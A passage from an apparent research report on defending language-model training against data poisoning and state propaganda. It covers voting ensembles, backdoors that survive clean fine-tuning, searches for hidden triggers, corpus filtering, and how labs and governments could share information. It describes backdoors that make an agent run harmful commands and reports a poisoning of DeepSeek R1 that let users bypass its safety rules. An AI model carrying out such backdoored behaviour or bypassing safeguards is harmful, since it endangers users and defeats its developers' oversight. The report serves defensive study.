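where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. If 400 of 500 models choose one answer and 100 choose another, the gap is 300, and the answer is safe against 149 poisoned examples. If all 500 agree, it is safe against 249.

This formula guarantees that an answer will not change at all. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful output. That number is often more relevant, since many changes of wording are harmless.

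One defence was tested on 500 models that choose which software tool to use. Each model had about a billion parameters and was trained on a separate share of 50,000 examples. In the median case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the group choose a different tool.

The main drawback is computing time. An answer took 150 seconds on a single processor, instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Each model also learned from only 100 examples. Together, the models chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a model with no extra training. Adjusting only the last three layers of each model made answers up to six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54 per cent and the median protection to 163 examples.

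The guarantees were weaker for preference data. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset among 20 models, so the guarantee could hold against at most nine poisoned pairs. At that limit, simple voting guaranteed the first token of the answer for 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Adding a run-off between the leading candidates raised this to between 42 and 62 per cent, but the guarantee still covered about one token per answer on average. The simulated users in *LLM Hypnosis* supplied 200 false ratings, far more than the guarantee could cover.

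In practice, voting worked better than the proof could promise. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs to promote particular subjects, then compared one model trained on all the data with a group of 20. These are some of the results when the models chose their words more randomly:

| Model | Subject | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 20 models voting |
|---|---|---|---|
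| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion parameters | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |

Nearly every model in the group must have been trained on some poisoned pairs, so the guarantee did not apply. Each model's share, about a twentieth of the poisoned pairs, may have been too small to teach it the behaviour reliably. If so, an attacker could respond by supplying more pairs.

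Voting among models fine-tuned on separate groups of data also doesn't protect against poison from pretraining. The models all start from the same pretrained model, so they would inherit any backdoor in it and could vote unanimously for the attacker's answer. Dividing the pretraining corpus instead would leave each model with only a fraction of the text. It would also fail against state media, which is plentiful enough to appear in every group.

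Researchers are trying to reduce the computation such guarantees require. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one bad example controls a whole model, and calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. In some cases, ten models gave a stronger guarantee than 1,000 under the older method. These results cover only false labels in image tasks, and the calculation for each network uses a simplified mathematical model of it.

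All these guarantees assume a fixed dataset. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches a model learn from feedback and adjusts the attack in response, much as a group of fake users might with a product that retrains every few hours. In their setup, each new data point has a fixed chance of being false, and the attacker can choose the false value within set limits.

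Bose and colleagues worked out limits on how much an attacker can distort estimates of an average and simple classifiers that separate two categories with a straight boundary. In a simplified version of their averaging example, ratings run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of them are false. In the long run, the attacker can shift the expected average by at most 0.01, whatever the timing of the false ratings. Allowing only a narrow range of values therefore limits the damage. Language models are far more complicated, and they leave extensions to such models to future work.

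### Further training on clean data

Developers train every chatbot further after pretraining, so a defence that relied on this training would add little work. But the training did not remove the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model to make it run a harmful command. With ordinary text as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 92.0 per cent of tasks after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With a rare string, the success rate fell from 13.1 to 10.5 per cent over the same stages.

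Before any of this training, the attack rarely worked, because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests it would receive. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. General ability tests would not reveal the poisoning either, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean ones.

Further training did weaken the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, so it may be more useful against some kinds of tilt. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the model can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These controls limit the harm even if nobody finds the trigger, but they cannot correct a slanted answer about a war.

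### Searching for a hidden trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator could find a trigger in a finished model. They made about 800 models with backdoors, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters each. The investigator had the model's parameters and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

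In the most successful method, Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real search would be harder than this test, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tested each token in the position where they had planted the trigger. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Single tokens already require about 3.6 million test prompts (24,000 × 150), and there are 576 million possible pairs.

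Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger, instead of choosing one from a list, never found the real one. They found jailbreaks, which make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. The token search also produced false positives. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false positives by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's parameters and its behaviour.

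A backdoor triggered by meaning was easier to set off. After the researchers planted one triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it in up to 97 per cent of tests. If political backdoors generally respond to other politicians' names in this way, an investigator could find one without guessing the exact name.

The attack closest to narrative tilt made models write negatively about Elon Musk when he came up. It worked in 55 to 100 per cent of relevant answers, depending on the model. A search for odd tokens would miss it because the attack inserts no trigger. Asking about Musk would reveal it immediately, but a developer cannot ask about every person and event that a government might care about.

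Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, since some backdoors changed these scores by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured the changes against clean versions of the same models, which their investigator would not have. Some attacks raised the score and others lowered it, so a single result would be hard to interpret.

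The researchers tried removing backdoors by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of certain components cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21 per cent to between 7 and 10 per cent, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Pruning worked less well against backdoors that made answers negative. When the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the components, these backdoors became more active and general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

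These backdoors came from fine-tuning data that was usually 10 per cent poisoned. Backdoors from pretraining, where the poisoned share would be far smaller, may be harder or easier to find.

### Retraining

Retraining helps only if the developer knows which text to leave out. After a tip about a hostile domain, the developer can use provenance records to identify which models trained on its pages, and text matching to find some of the copies on other sites.

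The computing time needed to retrain a poisoned model depends on when the poisoned data entered training. TildeOpen is far smaller than the leading commercial models, yet repeating its training would take another 1.5 million GPU-hours. Repeating fine-tuning takes much less time, especially if the developer has divided the data among separate models. Ghitu and Wicker could train and deploy their 500 small models in under two hours on one processor, so replacing the one that had learned from a bad example would probably take less than a minute.

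## Which platform defences carry over to AI training

Social networks, search engines and Wikipedia faced state influence operations and commercial spam years before AI developers did. A practice that worked for them will work for a developer only if the signal it relies on, or the obstacle it puts in an attacker's way, also exists in AI training. Hardly anyone has tested these practices on training data, so the last three columns of the table are judgements about how much of each signal a developer has.

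| Practice | Did it hold up as attacks grew? | What made it work | Web corpora | Preference data | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network takedowns | Largely on Facebook, though operators moved elsewhere | Links between accounts, such as devices and payments | Weak: shared servers, page templates, copied text | Strong, if the company keeps account records | Moderate: same links as web corpora, but quick removal |
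| Raising the cost of accounts | Against some spammers, not against states | Phone numbers and identity checks | None for an attacker's own site, weak for comments | Moderate for users, stronger for paid raters | None |
| Demoting low-reputation sources | Mostly, except on subjects with little coverage | A reputation that takes years to build | Moderate: domain lists and site age | Moderate: a rater's past accuracy | Strong, except in data voids |
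| Chokepoints | Against pirated software, less against pharmacies | Banks that sellers struggled to replace | Weak against attackers, but most text passes through a few archives | The same, with a few data suppliers | The same, with a few search indexes |
| Sharing leads | Yes, until US agencies withdrew | Evidence that only one party can see | Strong: domains and text | Weak: each company has its own accounts | Strong: domains |
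| Measuring prevalence | Yes, but it only measures | Random samples and careful reviewers | Strong for tilt, useless for backdoors | Moderate: reviewers can judge a sample again | Strong for companies that hold users' questions |
| Delaying new content | Promising on Wikipedia, little tested elsewhere | Time for others to notice a problem | Strong | Moderate, but it slows improvement | Weak: users want today's news |

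### Text without accounts

Meta's *Security* describes taking down a whole network at once. Meta needs records such as login addresses and devices to do this. A crawler collects only the finished page. The owner of a news site may be able to see that 400 comments came from one computer, but the text that reaches a training corpus doesn't include that information.

Site owners therefore have to carry out some of the defence. Graf and colleagues suggest that they limit how fast anyone can post and that they use moderation tools to flag repetitive comments. Owners already have a reason to remove spam that annoys their readers, but they have much less reason to look for fluent, harmless-looking comments that would damage only someone else's language model.

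A developer can still find some connections between websites. Viginum connected the Pravda sites through shared servers and page templates, and the templates are part of the code that Common Crawl saves. Text extraction removes this code, so a developer who wants to group sites by operator should do it before extraction and label each document with its group.

Raising the price of accounts protects a web corpus even less, because nobody needs an account to publish on their own domain. Where accounts are necessary, the price would have to rise enormously to deter a government. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the most capable states as able to assign 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to a top-priority operation.

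### A thousand poisoned pages in a billion

Without links between pages, a filter has to judge each page by itself, and poisoned pages are extremely rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion pages, of which 1,000 are poisoned. A filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones:

poisoned pages caught = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

clean pages flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10 million

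Only about one flagged page in 11,000 is poisoned. At a minute per page, checking all the flagged pages would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. The developer could instead delete all 10 million, which is only 1 per cent of the corpus, but 100 poisoned pages would remain. The loss might also fall mostly on one subject or one small language, because a filter's mistakes are seldom spread evenly.

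A better filter lets fewer poisoned documents through but does not solve the problem. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a corpus of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of the poison. For 250 poisoned documents to get through, the attacker's documents would need to make up only about 0.0003 per cent of the text.

Now suppose the developer can group the pages by site. Every site in the corpus has 50 pages, and the attacker's 1,000 pages fill 20 sites. The developer flags a site if the filter has flagged at least ten of its pages. On average, the filter would flag about 45 pages on an attacker's site and half a page on a clean one. If the filter's mistakes were random, only about one clean site in 14 billion would reach ten, so the developer would probably flag no clean sites in a corpus of 20 million sites.

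Real mistakes are not random. A filter that dislikes one page of a site about folk medicine will probably dislike the rest. If it misjudges one clean site in 10,000 this way, the comparison looks like this:

| | Judging each page | Judging each site |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pages flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Clean pages flagged | About 10 million | About 100,000 |
| Items for a person to check | About 10 million pages | 2,020 sites |

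Grouping also catches the 100 poisoned pages that the filter missed, because they are on the same sites as the pages the filter caught. A few people could check 2,020 sites in a month or two.

The obvious way for an attacker to evade grouping by domain is to put one page on each of 1,000 sites. The developer then has to group pages by shared servers, templates or wording. If the attacker posts comments on strangers' websites, the servers and templates aren't the attacker's, so only the wording can link the comments. Grouping is therefore much more useful against a network like Pravda than against scattered comments.

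### Reputation

Search engines lack account data, so they judge sites by their history and by who links to them. Chatbots that search the web can use the same judgements, but they have not always done so. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that almost one-fifth of chatbot answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. Sanctioned outlets should be the easiest sources to demote, since the EU publishes the list. Some of the chatbots also had trouble recognising state content that other websites had republished.

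Links from trusted sites can also make a site look more reputable than it is. DFRLab and CheckFirst found Pravda links on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, which X's users write to correct misleading posts. Riddle reports that Viginum documented systematic insertion of such links into Wikipedia articles, which is an old tactic. A ranking system that treats a link from Wikipedia as a sign of quality would then raise the ranking of a site when it should lower it.

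Developers often score the text in a web corpus instead of using reputation, but these scores are a poor substitute. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Its results suggest that curation pipelines keep documents for having the right format, even when the contents are faulty. In one set of documents, 66.5 per cent had defects.

An attacker can get around a list of bad domains by registering new ones. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's warning that new Pravda domains could appear the day after a developer blocked all the existing ones. A developer could instead give every new domain a low weight until it had built up a record, so that registering another would gain the attacker little. Attackers could still buy expired domains along with their history,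 and the rule would also penalise honest new publishers. The penalty would be worst in small languages, where a few new sites may supply much of the recent text.

### Delay

Holding back new content suits pretraining better than any other part of AI development, because web text already takes months to reach a model. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back copies of Wikipedia for a day, but a corpus developer could wait much longer. Before training, the developer could then check whether each page still exists and whether anyone has identified its domain as part of an operation.

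The history of the Pravda network suggests that holding back new domains for a year would help, if developers used what investigators published. The five original Pravda sites appeared in 2023, and Viginum exposed them in February 2024, so a developer who waited a year would have had Viginum's list before using most of their pages. The network's English-language site could have been caught without the delay, because nearly all of its pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl arrived after November 2024, when the network was already well known.

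Common Crawl is an archive with no commitment to exclude propaganda, so the pages' presence there is not necessarily a failure. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* found a similar gap later in the data pipeline. Common Crawl holds 564 documents from three anti-AI tool addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated pages, also reached FineWeb. One page is harmless, but it shows that publicly available information does not automatically reach corpus developers.

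Delay makes retrieval less useful, since a chatbot that ignored pages less than a month old could not answer questions about this week's election. Some delay is practical for ratings. A company could ignore ratings from new accounts until those accounts had some history of ordinary use, much as English Wikipedia keeps new editors from editing its most contested articles. Cursor, which retrains its model every few hours, could still wait for an account to build up that history, but would have little time to examine each batch of responses.

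### Chokepoints on the developer's side

The chokepoints in AI training are on the developers' side, and a state that wants to poison a corpus has no equivalent of the spammers' banks. Many corpora come from Common Crawl, a few companies sell most of the preference data that several large laboratories use, and chatbots draw on a small number of search indexes. One good check at such a point can protect many models. DFRLab recommends auditing important archives so that developers can filter out harmful material before training the next generation of models. It expects this to matter most for smaller developers and open models, which rely more on public data and are less likely to have rigorous quality controls.

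The same concentration makes these places attractive to an attacker, as the breach at Mercor showed. The operators could also see a shared list of suspect sites and abandon any domain on it. Governments would have a reason to press the list's owner to add their critics' sites.

### Ratings are the closest match

When someone rates a chatbot's answer, the company usually knows the account, and may know its device, payment method and earlier conversations. Platforms use this kind of evidence to connect fake accounts, so network takedowns should carry over well. The company has to look for links between accounts before it separates feedback from users' identities. It could then replace each identity with a random group number, so that engineers could later delete everything a group submitted without knowing who the users were.

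A company that collects ratings has an easier job than a social network. Facebook likes are public, so someone who buys them can count how many survive. Because ratings are kept in the company's own records, the company can give them no weight without telling anyone, and the attacker would go on paying for accounts that no longer had any effect.

False alarms also do less harm in AI training than on a social network. A network that deletes a real person's account may cut them off from friends or customers, and has to deal with their appeal. A user loses almost nothing when an AI company ignores their rating. If a filter wrongly discarded 1 per cent of 10 million ratings, the company would still have 9.9 million, so it can be far stricter than Facebook unless the filter mostly discards sincere minority opinions.

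Platform defences carry over less well to paid raters. The supplier holds the raters' identity documents and login records, and the developer may receive only finished judgements. Unless a contract gives the developer access to those records, it knows almost as little about who produced the judgements as it does about who wrote crawled text.

### Slow harm and slow learning

A takedown on a social network is still useful six months late, because once Meta removes an influence operation's posts, nobody sees them again. But if a developer finds planted text six months after training on it, the model has already learned from it. So for pretraining, detection is mostly useful before the training run.

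The delay also hurts the attacker. DFRLab concludes that the success of poisoning varies greatly and often depends on chance. Glassbridge's operators, if they wanted to reach language models at all, had no quick way to learn that Common Crawl was saving empty pages.

Developers can preserve this advantage by keeping their filters secret, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend. An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works will find it harder to write text that gets past it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend planting known bad samples to check that the filter still catches them, in case someone has tampered with it. Open projects such as Olmo can't keep their filters secret without giving up much of their purpose. Secrecy has a drawback for companies too, because it prevents outside researchers from testing their filters.

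Slow feedback protects less against backdoors than against tilt, because after a model's release an attacker can type in the trigger and immediately see whether it works.

### Sharing leads between laboratories

The leading AI companies already have an agreement under which they could warn each other about poisoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, arranged it in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as hostile groups and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. Data poisoning is listed as an example of a weakness. Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving their defences.

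It is unclear whether they have used the agreement for this purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but describes no case of poisoning. Members may have had no cases to share, or may have kept them confidential.

Rivals cooperate when they all stand to lose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. A company has less reason to report poisoned data, because it would have to admit that its own corpus was contaminated, and the warning would mainly help competitors that had crawled the same pages. The Forum notes that companies share less if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or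 a competitive disadvantage.

The agreement also suits backdoors better than narrative tilt, because the Forum limits it to the most serious and distinctive risks of advanced AI. Documents that plant a hidden behaviour clearly qualify, but a list of state-run news sites may not. The developers who rely most on public crawls, such as the Allen Institute for AI and Tilde, are not among the six participants. The Forum plans to extend sharing to non-members, beginning with other companies that build frontier models.

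Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, run by the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange intelligence. The agencies could tell companies which government was behind an attack, and the companies could supply technical details and early warnings. This would replace some of the tips that platforms lost when US agencies closed their teams on foreign influence. Banerjee and Aarne add that existing antitrust exemptions may not cover sharing information about data poisoning, so the department should create an explicit one.

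The government's plans are narrower. The White House's AI Action Plan called for a centre of this kind, but Banerjee and Aarne object that it concentrates on critical industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that build it. A federal official told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft memo was going through the government, with no timeline. In July 2026, the White House announced a separate group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That group deals with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which are a different problem from misleading text.

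Legal protection is uncertain as well. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains that a 2015 law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose. A web address that spreads malware obviously qualifies, but it is doubtful that one with slanted articles does. The law was also close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

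In August 2026, more than 120 organisations proposed a broader industry scheme for confidentially reporting AI security incidents and near misses, described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Its reviews would cover the outside components that AI systems depend on, and it might publish detection rules. The scheme could also cover poisoned training data, although NVIDIA presents it mainly as a response to incidents involving AI agents.

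Laboratories that find poisoned web text would probably help each other most by exchanging domain names and fingerprints of the text, which are short codes that also match near-copies. Another laboratory could then search its own corpus without revealing what was in it. Information about rating accounts is harder to share, because the same person may use different details with each company and privacy law may restrict what companies can pass on.

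### Is the platform record reassuring?

Meta's takedown record is limited evidence that AI developers can keep state manipulation down to a tolerable level. States have mounted well-funded attacks on Facebook for years, and most of the operations that Meta caught reached few people. But the record includes only operations that someone found, and reducing the size of an operation may not stop an attack that needs just a few documents.

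The Russian operation Secondary Infektion shows how long a campaign can stay hidden. Facebook first found a small cluster of its accounts in May 2019. Graphika then uncovered more than 2,500 pieces of content that the operation had posted over six years, in seven languages and on more than 300 platforms and forums. The operation had escaped notice largely by using accounts once and then abandoning them.

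The usual reply is that hiding so well made Secondary Infektion ineffective. Single-use accounts never gain followers, and Free Russia Forum's *The Russian Disinfo Operation You Never Heard About* (2020) describes the operation as apparently less influential than the Internet Research Agency for this reason. An operation that reaches millions on a social network is hard to hide, so undiscovered operations are probably small.

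That reply is much weaker for AI training, because a crawler can collect a forum post that nobody has read. The 2,500 items that Graphika found are ten times the number of documents that planted a simple backdoor in experiments. Secondary Infektion's posts were ordinary propaganda and would not have planted a backdoor, but a similar operation could place text designed to plant one. However, a saved corpus doesn't change, so once investigators have identified part of an operation, they can search it for the rest, even if the operators have deleted the originals.

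At least one person appears to have poisoned a commercial model from outside the company that developed it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 later trained on, and that text let users bypass the model's safety rules. The attack became public because Pliny co-wrote an account of it, whereas an intelligence service would have kept it secret.

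The difference in how much content an attacker needs to get through is a more serious problem for the comparison. An influence operation has largely failed if Meta removes 90 per cent of its posts before anyone sees them, but a corpus filter that removes 90 per cent of the poisoned documents may still let through enough to create a backdoor.

There are good replies to this too, but they come from experiments on language models rather than from the platforms' record. In those experiments, 250 documents only made models write gibberish, and Hu and colleagues needed far more text to make an agent run a harmful command. A state would also need to get the trigger to the model at a useful moment, for example by hiding it in a file that the target's coding assistant would read.

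Volume does matter for narrative tilt, and the platforms' experience with covert networks is more encouraging here. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. However, the takedown record leaves out openly state-run media, which supply far more training text than the covert networks researchers have counted.

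The record may also be going out of date. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) interviewed specialists in election integrity, scams, child safety, harassment and extremism, and those in all five fields said generative AI was strengthening both attackers and defenders. Platforms built many of their defences when a human operator needed hours to create a convincing fake person, but a language model can now write that person's posts in seconds.
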